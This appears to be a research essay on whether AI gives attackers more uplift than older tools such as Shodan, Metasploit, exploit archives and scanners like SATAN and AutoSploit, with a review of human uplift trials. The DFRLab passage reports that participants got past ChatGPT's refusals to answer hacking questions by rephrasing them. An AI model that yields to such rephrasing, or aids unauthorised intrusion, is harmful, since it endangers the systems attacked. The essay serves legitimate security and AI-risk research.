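The timing of attacks also suggests that many attackers don't use an index. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put 320 honeypots online with insecure remote logins, file sharing and databases. Attackers compromised 80% of them within 24 hours. Shodan took more than three days on average to find a new machine in the 2024 test, and up to 19 days in Bodenheim's. Censys averaged about 12 hours in 2024, so it could have found some of the honeypots before attackers did, but the speed of the break-ins suggests that attackers were scanning constantly.

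Scans by device search engines look similar to scans by attackers. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys accounts for only 1–2% of the scanning that a typical cloud machine receives. Wu and colleagues did find a difference in the ports that visitors to their honeypots probed most. Four device search engines favoured ports used by encrypted websites, while all other visitors, whom the paper describes as usually real attackers, concentrated on those used for Telnet, remote desktops and Windows file sharing. This comparison leaves out attackers who looked up their targets in an index, since they had no need to scan.

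Random scanning works well for common targets but badly for rare ones. If a million vulnerable machines are online, a random probe finds one about every 4,300 attempts, and a botnet can make that many in moments. Some industrial protocols in the Censys data had fewer than 50 working services worldwide, so finding one at random takes more than 85 million probes on average. A fast scanner such as ZMap can send that many in about a minute, but its user has to know which port to try and have software that can recognise the equipment from its reply. The operator of a device search engine has already done this scanning and identification for its users.

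A device search engine probably adds very little for an attacker who wants any badly secured camera, but quite a lot for one who wants an unusual device or a particular organisation's equipment. The same is true of AI. A model that finds exposed cameras is doing what free software has done for a decade. A model that can work out which of several thousand unlabelled control panels belongs to a certain town's waterworks would be doing something that neither Mirai nor ZMap does, although a patient person with Shodan might manage it.

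### How much the engines collect

Device search engines can also give attackers more than a list of addresses. From March 2023 to March 2024, Wu and colleagues ran 28 honeypots in Tokyo, Singapore, Beijing and Shenzhen to study how extensively four of these engines (Censys, Shodan and the Chinese services FOFA and ZoomEye) examine a machine.

The researchers first had to recognise the engines' traffic, because most of the engines don't identify themselves. Some services repeat a visitor's address in their reply, for example in an error message. When a search engine scans such a service, it publishes a reply that contains its own scanner's address. The researchers collected 1,407 scanner addresses from these replies and found 839 of them in the honeypots' records.

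All four engines did more than identify services. Depending on the engine and the service, they tried to log in anonymously or requested system details or lists of a database's contents. Shodan tried to open 25 sensitive pages on decoy cameras, and its paying customers could see about 904,000 images from cameras and remote desktops. Owners had trouble avoiding these probes. FOFA replaced its scanner addresses about every three months, which defeats a simple block list. The engines also checked ports next to the usual ones, so moving a service to a neighbouring port didn't hide it.

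Some of this information removes the need for an exploit. About 75% of the 79,664 Redis databases that Shodan listed had answered a request for system information without requiring a password. Anyone searching Shodan can therefore see which databases are open as well as where they are. For the open ones, Shodan replaces most of the attacker's work in the first four stages of an attack.

Whether a scan counts as intrusive depends on the definition, and Wu and colleagues use a broad one. They classify as infiltration almost any request sent after a service has identified itself, including a request for its version number. By that definition, Censys infiltrated six kinds of service, although it says it never logs in or reads databases. Durumeric and colleagues reply that detecting a service isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerously exposed or who owns it, and that both facts are needed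 to get it fixed. The example of the water utilities supports their argument. But the same details help attackers, and the honeypot records show requests that go well beyond finding an owner.

In its early years, Censys gave open access to all its data for non-commercial use. It now withholds data on control systems and vulnerabilities by default and asks users to state a specific need for it, partly because malicious users had gained access through its programme for researchers. This complicates any comparison of AI with "a device search engine" that doesn't specify the level of access. A newcomer with a basic Censys account may see less industrial equipment than the scans have found, while an approved researcher, or an attacker posing as one, may see much more.

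## Exploit databases and ready-made attack frameworks

A search engine or scanner can show an attacker that a machine probably runs flawed software. The attacker usually also needs an exploit to get in, and for more than twenty years many exploits have been available to download for free.

The security company OffSec runs Exploit-DB, an archive started in 2004 of exploits that thousands of people have written and submitted. Anyone can search it and read the code. Palo Alto Networks counted 45,450 exploits there and found that web applications had been the most popular targets since 2003. Web applications are also the targets that dorking finds best.

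Metasploit, first released at the end of 2003, is a program that runs exploits. It separates the exploit, which gets into the machine, from the payload, the code that runs there afterwards. The user picks one of each and names a target, and Metasploit combines them. Security testers use it on systems they have permission to attack. Commercial products already did similar things when it came out, but Metasploit is free.

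### Proofs of concept and packaged exploits

Much published exploit code is a proof of concept, written to show that a flaw is real. It may only crash the program, or work on a single version. An attacker may have to adapt it to other versions, make it reliable and add code that does something useful after entry. With a packaged exploit, such as those in Metasploit, someone else has already done this work.

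How much an AI that adapts code can add depends largely on this difference. Suppose attackers are interested in 100 known flaws. Ten have packaged exploits, 30 have only a proof of concept and 60 have no public code. A beginner can use only the packaged exploits, while a skilled attacker can also adapt 80% of the proofs of concept. One AI model adapts proofs of concept at the same 80% rate, and a stronger one can also write exploits for 80% of the flaws that have no public code.

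| Usable flaws out of 100 (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI that adapts code | With AI that also writes exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10 | 34 | 82 |
| Skilled attacker | 34 | 34 | 82 |

The weaker model more than triples the beginner's options. It gives the skilled attacker no new ones, though it may save them a lot of time. If all 40 flaws with public code had packaged exploits, the model would give neither attacker new options.

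The stronger kind of AI already exists. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents had only a rough idea of a flaw but found it before the public patch (the software update that fixes it). Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the framework worked without a human.

### How many flaws have public exploits

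Most publicly known flaws receive a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which lets researchers match them with exploits. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) checked 75,807 flaws from a six-year period against two common exploit collections and found public exploits for only 3,164 of them (4.2%). Some types of flaw were much more likely to have an exploit than others, while a high severity score raised the chance only slightly.

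When an exploit did appear, it usually appeared quickly, with a median delay of two days. The mean was 91 days because some exploits came very late. The faster half averaged no more than two days, so the slower half must have averaged at least 180.

Other counts give very different shares. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) found exploit code for 6.5% of the flaws published from 2017 to 2020. An earlier volume found it for 22.4% of those published from 1999 to 2017. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts the share at 19% for flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. The companies search different places and use different definitions, so these figures don't establish a trend.

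Counting exploits has also become harder because people now publish AI-written ones that may not work. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, found more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. It linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of them nonfunctional or misleading. An attacker gains nothing from a broken exploit and may lose time testing it.

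### Metasploit's trace in honeypots

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for Metasploit in four years of records from honeypots at about 50 sites in 30 countries, with three simulated machines at each site. The honeypots did not record which program an attacker used, so the researchers had to recognise Metasploit from its traffic.

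They first attacked a laboratory copy of the honeypots with the exploits in Metasploit 2.7, trying every available payload, and got about 4,000 recordings. They compared these with about 150,000 "clusters" in the honeypot database, each a group of internet addresses that had behaved in nearly the same way. A cluster matched a recording if it had contacted the same ports in the same order and sent a similar number of packets to each machine.

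About 19,000 clusters matched, including 3,287 for one exploit, but many of these clusters probably came from other programs that contacted the same ports. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier therefore kept only clusters whose timing fitted Metasploit's releases.

| Reason for keeping the cluster | Clusters | Share of all clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic resembled Metasploit's | about 19,000 | 13% |
| Of those, activity peaked around the exploit's first release | 700 | 0.5% |
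| Of the rest, activity peaked around a later Metasploit release | about 1,300 | 0.9% |
| Of the rest, first appeared within two days of a release | 80 | 0.05% |

The last three rows add up to about 1.4% of all clusters. Clusters vary in size, so the share of attacks may differ, but the researchers called the number of attacks "fairly small". They were more surprised that Metasploit attacks surged around an exploit's release date and stopped after a day or two. They had expected "script kiddies", unskilled people who run other people's tools, to take up each new exploit gradually over days or weeks. They concluded that organised groups were watching for new exploits and immediately trying them on machines around the world.

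This result is partly due to the study's method. A beginner who downloaded Metasploit and tried a year-old exploit would usually have failed the timing tests, so the study could hardly have detected the people it was meant to find. The 1.4% figure is probably too low for the same reason. The 150 simulated machines also mostly record attackers who try addresses indiscriminately, and would rarely record someone using Metasploit against a chosen company.

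Some of the attacks came a day or two before the Metasploit release, so Metasploit can't have caused them. Those attackers must have written the exploit themselves or gotten it from somewhere else.

### Fifteen times as much exploitation

Kenna Security sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first. For Volume 7, it paid the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse data from nearly 500 organisations together with attack detections from the security company Fortinet and others. Of 59,695 flaws, 6.5% had public exploit code, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers had exploited a fifth of the flaws with public code, compared with about 2.6% of those without.

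Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity and affected six times as many organisations. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that about two thirds of observed exploitations had no known public code. This is true as a share of exploited flaws, but not as a share of attacks. If the other third of flaws had 15 times as much activity each, they accounted for about 90% of all the activity.

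Public exploit code and heavy exploitation are correlated, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. People are more likely to write exploits for flaws in popular software that anyone can reach over the internet, and attackers prefer the same flaws. Researchers may also publish code because attacks have already begun. The 15-fold comparison doesn't separate flaws whose code came before the attacks from those whose code came after.

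Kenna made one comparison within a single type of flaw. Among flaws that let an outsider run code on the victim's machine, the ratio rose to nearly 30. This is evidence against the idea that public code merely marks the more dangerous types, but the flaws with code may still have been in more widely used software. Across software makers, the report calls the link between published code and exploitation "fairly loose". Apple had the second-highest share of flaws with public code but was one of the exceptions to the pattern.

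Differences in detection may also inflate the ratio. Security products recognise many attacks by signatures, which are descriptions of known malicious traffic, and public code makes signatures easier to write. Kenna Security conceded in *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) that publishing code might speed up the detection of attacks rather than the attacks. Volume 7 tested this idea and rejected it, because signatures tended to arrive later when code came out before the patch. But that test concerned timing and didn't establish whether sensors miss a larger share of attacks on flaws with no public code, which would raise the 15-fold figure.

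These explanations multiply:

observed ratio = effect of public code × effect of attractiveness × effect of detection

For example, if attackers would have exploited the flaws with public code three times as much anyway, and sensors were twice as good at noticing those attacks, the code itself would account for a factor of only 2.5 out of 15. Nobody has measured these factors separately, but it would be surprising if the code had no effect, since packaged exploits save attackers work.

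### The 98-day head start

The same report says that exploitation moved an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. This figure compares how exploitation builds up over two years for vulnerabilities with and without exploit code before the patch. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a summary of the report, incorrectly describes it as how much earlier exploitation "starts". Kenna's 2020 analysis had put the shift at 47 days, and the later report explains that the shift grows with the length of time studied.

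The comparison also counts time from the patch's release, so a slow software maker can create a shift by itself. Suppose two flaws become public on the same day, exploit code for each appears 30 days later, and attacks on both begin 60 days after disclosure. One maker releases a patch on the day of disclosure and the other takes 90 days. Attacks on the first flaw then begin 60 days after its patch and attacks on the second begin 30 days before its patch, a 90-day difference even though the attackers behaved identically. More than 80% of the exploited flaws in the 2020 analysis had a patch by the time they joined the CVE list, which limits this problem, but slow patches are probably more common among flaws whose exploit code came out first.

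Kenna's evidence is better on whether publishing exploit code early makes companies fix flaws faster. Companies took 63 days on average to fix a flaw when the exploit code came out before the patch, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. This is useful for the dispute over whether to publish exploits at all, though the two groups of flaws may differ in other ways.

### How soon attackers exploit new flaws

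Attackers were exploiting some flaws within days of disclosure long before AI could write exploits. By 2007, honeypots had recorded attackers trying new Metasploit exploits within a day of their release. In Kenna's sample of 473 exploited flaws from 2019, more than half had public exploit code by the time they were added to the CVE list. Attackers had exploited about 7% of the flaws before a CVE entry, patch or public exploit code existed.

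VulnCheck's data cover the period in which AI became much more capable. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 23.6% of exploited flaws newly recorded in 2024 had evidence of exploitation by the day they were added to the CVE list, and that this share rose to 29.0% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 23.4%, while the median time from CVE publication to recorded exploitation dropped from 120 days to 80 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

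A median can fall even if attackers aren't exploiting new flaws any faster. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) are more informative.

| Time from CVE publication to recorded exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 10% | 11% |
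| More than 2 years | 26% | 19% |

The share within 31 days (the top two rows combined) barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in early 2026. The median fell partly because fewer very old flaws joined the list. But within that group, exploitation shifted from before publication to soon after it. AI that turns patches and proofs of concept into working exploits would probably increase the 1–31 day group, which had 75 flaws in six months, versus 80 in all of 2025.

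Changes in reporting could also explain this. The code behind VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* measures the time until VulnCheck listed a flaw as exploited, so faster reporting would shorten that time even if attackers kept the same pace. Flaws in website software, many in WordPress plugins, made up a third of the new listings, an unusually high share. Garrity concludes that early exploitation held steady, with roughly 200 flaws listed within 31 days, while the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months.

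The choice of list makes an even bigger difference. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint counted 239 exploited flaws, less than half of VulnCheck's 495, and reported only 82 on the list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time for a flaw to reach CISA's list had fallen from 8.5 days to 5.0. Someone who compares VulnCheck's 120 days for 2025 with Rapid7's 5.0 could mistake a change of list for a large effect of AI.

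Later data point more clearly towards a rise. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig (2026) reports in the news site The Record that Google attributed the increase mainly to flaws that were already public, not to attackers discovering new ones. In one case, a group exploited a flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

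Google's researchers thought it "possible" that attackers were finding it easier to use AI on patches and proofs of concept than to look for unknown flaws. The increase is consistent with that explanation, but also with a trend unrelated to AI. In April 2026, Google wrote that Chinese espionage groups had already shortened the time between disclosure and mass exploitation by getting better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them with one another.

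Speed matters less to attackers who are willing to use old flaws. Kenna found that organisations took about 900 days to fix half of their flaws in Linux and SAP software, compared with about 22 days for Google and Microsoft products, so a packaged exploit from two years ago may still work on many machines without any help from AI. Many intruders don't need an exploit. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of data breaches.

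Householder and colleagues found that the median wait for a public exploit, among flaws that got one, was only a couple of days, so AI can often save an attacker little more than that. It could make more difference for the roughly 96% of flaws in their study that had no public exploit. Many of those are of little use to anyone, but some are in equipment that only a few organisations own, and an attacker targeting one of those organisations may previously have had to write the exploit alone.

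## Disputes over releasing search and scanning tools

The older tools are easy to get because somebody chose to publish them or sell access to them. The releases of SATAN in April 1995 and AutoSploit in January 2018 caused public disputes. Each time, critics predicted a wave of attacks by people who could not have carried them out before, and others replied that attackers could already do everything the tool did. AI companies now face a similar choice about whether to release models that can break into computers.

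### SATAN

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) as a free scanner for administrators to use on their own networks. It looked for known weaknesses and suggested fixes, but it did not break into anything. Its exploratory mode could move on to machines the user had not named, so an administrator could accidentally scan a stranger's network.

On the eve of SATAN's release, Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that an industry newspaper had compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, had fired him over the plan, although he called it a mutual agreement. Farmer replied that SATAN only gave people information and that most of them would do right with it. Every flaw it looked for was already public, but Brown pointed out that the details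 were hard to find and collate, and that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look.

The official warnings were calmer. CERT/CC (1995), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helped sites deal with break-ins, examined a test version of SATAN and published an advisory before the release. It agreed that the flaws were not new, but said that making them easy for many people to find raised the threat to sites that had not fixed them. It also warned that modified versions might include code for breaking in. CIAC, a US government response team, said a large impact was "guaranteed" and that the safety of any system would depend on who used SATAN first.

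SATAN came out on 5 April 1995. Two days later, in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, Klaus (1995) told a security mailing list that he thought few intruders would use it. It needed a lot of memory and several other programs, and he thought most intruders could only run tools that required no thought. Ley (1995), writing from the German response team DFN-CERT, answered that anyone with a deep knowledge of computers could easily install the extra software. Both were probably right, since Klaus was describing most intruders and Ley was describing skilled ones.

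Klaus had a commercial interest in the dispute because he sold a rival scanner, the Internet Security Scanner (ISS), which also had a free version. In a second message, he wrote that intruders already had their own tools, but he disliked SATAN's "control-free" release. He had limited the commercial ISS to scanning particular networks and had not heard of any intruder using it.

### Did break-ins rise after SATAN?

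Klaus had asked whether CERT was seeing a dramatic increase in break-ins. Its yearly totals show no such increase in 1995, when SATAN was released. CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* lists 1,334 reported incidents in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, so annual growth fell from 75% to 3%.

Some of this slowdown came from changes in reporting. CERT/CC said that many sites now reported to other response teams or handled repeat incidents themselves, and that its staff had become better at recognising when several reports belonged to one large incident.

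Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, reconstructed 4,299 incidents from CERT's records and found that the number of incidents fell slightly between 1994 and 1995. Because one incident can involve a single site or thousands, Howard also estimated how many sites had an incident under way on each day. By that measure, successful break-ins spiked in June 1995, two months after SATAN's release. They had also spiked in February 1994, more than a year before the release, apparently because of one or more large incidents. The June spike could have had the same cause, so its timing alone is weak evidence that SATAN led to more break-ins.

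In the records that list the tools intruders used, Howard found SATAN in 21 incidents and ISS in 93. But SATAN was public for only the last nine months of the period, while the ISS entries cover almost three years, so each scanner appeared in two to three incidents a month. SATAN seems to have become one more scanner among several. The records can't show whether the people who used it would otherwise have used ISS or done nothing.

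CERT's staff often didn't write down which tool an intruder had used. Their records mention password cracking in 448 incidents but name a password-cracking program in only 52. If they named scanners just as rarely, the 21 recorded SATAN incidents would imply a true count of about 180, which is still under a tenth of CERT's total for 1995.

Network logs, which don't depend on anyone filing a report, support the same conclusion. *A Brief History of Scanning* (Allman, Paxson and Terrell, 2007) examined logs of connections to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from June 1994 to December 2006. It counted an outside machine as a scanner if it failed to reach at least four of the laboratory's services, and at least twice as many as it reached successfully. Scanning began to increase in earnest in 1998, three years after SATAN's release. The study covered only one laboratory and sampled every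 30th day, so it includes only about nine days from the rest of 1995 after the release. It could easily have missed a short burst of scanning, but probably not a large, lasting increase.

The alarm over SATAN may have prevented some of the harm that critics predicted, if many administrators acted on the warnings. CERT's advisory told administrators what to fix before SATAN came out, and CIAC circulated details of IBM's patches afterwards. The records are good evidence that no disaster followed, but they don't rule out a modest rise in attacks, or a rise that faster patching cancelled out.

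### AutoSploit

A Twitter user called VectorSEC published AutoSploit at the end of January 2018. Given a type of software, the program fetched a list of matching machines from Shodan and tried Metasploit's exploits on them. Unlike SATAN, which only identified weaknesses, AutoSploit handled every step from finding a target to breaking in.

Vice quoted the security specialist Richard Bejtlich as saying that the tie to Shodan "puts it over the edge" and that there was no legitimate reason to put mass exploitation within reach of script kiddies. In SecurityWeek's *AutoSploit*, Chris Morales of the security company Vectra Networks predicted "a rash" of attacks on internet-connected devices.

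Others thought AutoSploit changed little. Jarno Niemela of F-Secure told SecurityWeek that his son had learned Metasploit at the age of ten, and that AutoSploit made something very easy "just a bit easier". The security company Hurricane Labs pointed out that Metasploit already had built-in support for Shodan and that moderately organised attackers were running their own similar scripts. David Harley of ESET took a position in between, saying that the functions were already accessible but that AutoSploit lowered the knowledge needed to use them.

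Nobody appears to have published a measurement of AutoSploit's effect, so there is no way to tell whether Morales or Niemela was right. The effect would have been hard to measure because victims would see ordinary Metasploit exploits, and the search for targets would leave a trace only at Shodan. Researchers could have set up decoys, some listed on Shodan and some not, and checked whether Metasploit attacks on the listed ones rose after the release, but they would have had to start before anyone had heard of AutoSploit.

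Craig Williams, quoted in Help Net Security's *AutoSploit*, objected that the program seemed designed for systems its user probably had no permission to attack, which he thought put it closer to malware. On this point, the case for AutoSploit is much weaker than the case for SATAN, because administrators already know the addresses of their own machines and gain almost nothing from a program that picks out strangers' machines.

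Rob Graham of Errata Security defended the release on other grounds. He argued that if script kiddies break into weak systems, the owners will fix them with little actual damage, before well-funded criminals or states get in. This assumes that the owners notice the break-ins and that beginners do little harm. *Network Attack Trend Analysis* (Rowland, 1997) relays a report by two security companies, WheelGroup and NetSolve, that unskilled intruders were easier to detect but also more prone to destructive acts when caught.

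### Substitutes and packaging

In both disputes, people who played down the danger argued that attackers already had substitutes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this "counterfactual possession" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Attackers may discover the knowledge themselves, get it from other attackers or read it in another publication. A release therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

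The form of the release changes who is in that zone. Suppose that 1,110 people want to attack a certain kind of system.

| Who can carry out the attack (all figures invented) | With no release | With a written description | With a packaged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 beginners | 0 | 10 | 700 |
| 100 people with some skill | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 experts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 810 |

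If the description is already public, whoever releases the tool can truthfully say that it contains nothing new, but the tool will still add 730 attackers. In this example, the substitutes argument applies to the experts but not the beginners.

The WheelGroup and NetSolve report describes a real case of this kind. In April 1997 CERT announced a flaw in a common type of mail server. The companies' sensors detected no attacks on it in May and very few in June. In late June, scripts that exploited the flaw spread through mailing lists and discussion groups, and between July and September the sensors detected 285 attempts, at all but one of the monitored sites. These attacks all targeted the same flaw, so the jump can't be due to differences between flaws, as Kenna's 15-fold difference might be. But the timing only suggests that the scripts caused the jump, since interest in the flaw may have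 grown for other reasons and prompted people to write them. The companies also sold protection against such attacks, and none of the attempts they recorded succeeded.

Packaging an attack as a tool seems to matter only if it makes the attack easy. The security company ReliaQuest saw no spike in attacks on BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows remote desktops, after a Metasploit module for it appeared. It attributed this to users having to install the module by hand and configure it for one target at a time. Klaus had made a similar point about SATAN, citing its memory requirements and the extra software it needed.

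Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of the substitutes argument, that a researcher may as well publish because another group soon will. If ten groups all reason this way, all ten publish, even though attackers would have had nothing if every group had held back. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable way to set a norm, but not to estimate uplift. An estimate of what AutoSploit added in 2018 has to account for the scripts that already existed, whether or not anyone should have published them.

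### Do defenders gain more?

Supporters of openness in computer security usually argue that a release helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this is often true of software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it easily. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source software, where programmers who learn of a flaw can improve the code, with minefields, where an army that publishes the location of its mines learns little in return.

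The argument fails where there is no cheap fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

SATAN is a good example for the argument that releasing scanning tools helps defenders. It came with advice on fixing what it found, and CERT/CC noted that administrators who ran it would get the same information as an attacker. But this helps only those who run the tool and act on the results. Publishing exploit code doesn't seem to make the others fix flaws faster. In Kenna's data, companies took ten days longer to fix a flaw when exploit code came out before the patch.

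### What poor records can hide

People who oppose a release can answer "nothing happened after SATAN" by pointing out that nobody records most attacks. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, gives two estimates of how often anyone reports an individual attack, taken from studies by US military agencies. One is about 1 in 140 and the other is 1 in 8. Howard defines an incident as a group of related attacks. If each attack has the same independent chance *p* of being reported, then for an incident made up of *n* attacks

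P(someone reports the incident) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Attacks in the incident | Chance of a report if *p* is 1 in 140 | Chance of a report if *p* is 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 7% | 74% |
| 100 | 51% | more than 99.9% |

CERT would probably have recorded a campaign against hundreds of machines, but probably not a beginner who tried SATAN on a few. Howard estimated that CERT missed at most 4% of severe incidents, meaning long-running break-ins that affected dozens of sites. CERT's figures are therefore good evidence that SATAN didn't cause a wave of large attacks, but poor evidence about small ones.

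Poor records can't count as evidence of harm either, because that objection would rule out every tool. Someone who suspects hidden harm can look for it with decoys, as researchers did for Shodan and Metasploit. Apparently nobody looked for harm from AutoSploit, so we can't say that a search found none.

### Restricting an AI model

AI researchers borrowed the language and arguments of these disputes. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling the software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe write that two master's students at Brown University then replicated GPT-2 and published the result to show that holding it back was futile.

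Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the norms of computer security apply to AI, because AI misuse often exploits people's habits rather than their software. They mentioned criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A software update cannot change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

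Their argument applies less to a model that breaks into computers, since software makers can patch many of the flaws it uses. Klaus told administrators that if they followed his security checklist, any scanner would be useless against their networks. But a model that can find new flaws, unlike SATAN, is still useful to attackers after everyone has patched the old ones.

AI models also increase the number of people a release can help. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) compares their users with script kiddies. The models of 2026 can break into networks, steal data and deploy ransomware with little detailed direction. In the invented example above, that would let many beginners carry out the attack, across many kinds of system.

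In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. The SATAN affair has precedents for this kind of restriction. CERT had a test version of SATAN before the public did, and used the time to tell administrators what to fix. Klaus's limits on the commercial ISS are an even closer match, because he too wanted defenders to have a powerful tool without giving it to everyone. The substitutes argument also applies to AI models. Holding back SATAN would have left attackers with ISS, and holding back one AI model achieves little if attackers can soon get another that is just as good.

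The comparison no longer holds after release if an AI company runs the model on its own computers. Farmer could not recall SATAN after people had copied it to sites around the world, but the company can refuse particular requests, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. It can also keep logs, and so might discover misuse that nobody would have reported to CERT, although outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish. The company can't take back exploits that users have already obtained. If someone steals the model or the company lets people download it, those copies are as hard to recall as SATAN was.

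Controlling access to an AI model also hurts defenders. Anyone could run SATAN on their own network or study how it worked, and within a week of its release CERT was mentioning new tools for detecting such scans. Defenders without access to a restricted model can't run it or study it, and withdrawing a model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers.

How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install patches. Suppose that the users with early access find a set of flaws, that software makers patch them immediately, and that the model goes on general release 90 days later. If owners install patches at a steady rate, and fix half of the affected machines in *h* days, then

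share of machines still exposed at release = 2^(−90/*h*)

At the patching speeds Kenna measured, the 90-day delay would leave about 6% of the machines exposed for Google and Microsoft products (*h* ≈ 22), but about 93% for Linux and SAP software (*h* ≈ 900). Lowering the Linux and SAP figure to 50% would take a delay of nearly two and a half years, and other developers would probably release a comparable model long before then.

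## What the control group may use in human trials

People who think AI adds little to hacking usually argue that attackers already have substitutes for it. A trial can test this by giving the control group those substitutes. Researchers have run several such trials in cybersecurity, with very different control groups.

### ChatGPT instead of a search engine

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* describes a week-long experiment that researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ran with four people in June 2023. Three participants had no coding experience and the fourth had three years of it. They played online games that teach the basics of breaking into systems. Some levels involved finding hidden files on a remote server, and others getting past a website's defences. For each level, participants used either ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other web resources.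 The researchers recorded how long each level took, how hard the participants found it and what they thought of each tool.

Participants found ChatGPT much faster than Google for simple server commands. It helped less with open-ended tasks, and it often refused direct questions about breaking in, although several participants got answers by rephrasing them. It also gave misleading answers. In one task, it produced a string with 25 of 30 characters correct, including those at the beginning and end, which made the mistake easy to miss. One participant spent more than an hour on a wrong path because of such an answer, and said that they had at least learned from the conflicting sources on Google not to trust what they found.

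Four people are too few to estimate uplift. The design also replaced the search engine with ChatGPT, whereas a real attacker has both and can check one against the other. The experiment can show which tool suits which task, but it probably understates how much a person with a search engine gains by adding AI.

### Llama 3 on top of search and hacking tools

Meta's trial of Llama 3 405B came closer to the choice a real attacker faces. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees took part. Half were offensive security experts, and the other half, whom Meta called novices, had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine and no AI, then an hour attacking a different machine with the search engine and Llama 3. In both hours they worked from a computer with hacking tools already installed.

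Meta divided each attack into four phases: finding out what the target was running, identifying a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study's leader corrected their reports against records of what they had typed.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with Llama 3 | 22% more (39, up from 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase, where the same person reached it both times | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
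| *p*-value for the difference in completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and both results are well above that. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour, and the average novice completed only about one of the four phases.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) summarises this result as insignificant uplift over open access to the internet. That summary omits the installed hacking tools, which probably helped participants in the control condition. Llama 3 might have made more difference to someone who started with only a web browser and had to find and set up a scanner.

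The statistically insignificant result in Meta's trial doesn't rule out an effect on novices. A rough calculation that treats the completed phases as independent events gives a 95% range from about 24% fewer phases to 94% more. The trial is decent evidence that Llama 3 didn't triple what novices could do in an hour, but it could easily have missed a gain of a third.

Another weakness is that the hour with AI always came second, although Meta randomised which machine each person attacked first. Participants may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised, or worse because some sessions ran into their meetings. Having half the participants start with Llama 3 would have balanced the practice, but they could then have used what they had learned from the model in the hour without it. Using separate groups with and without AI avoids both the practice effect and this carryover.

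Asking people whether AI helped them is a poor substitute for measuring whether it did. In Meta's survey, 22 of the 31 novices said they learned faster with Llama 3. But across all participants, favourable opinions of the model were almost uncorrelated with time saved (*r* was below 0.2).

### The RAND trial

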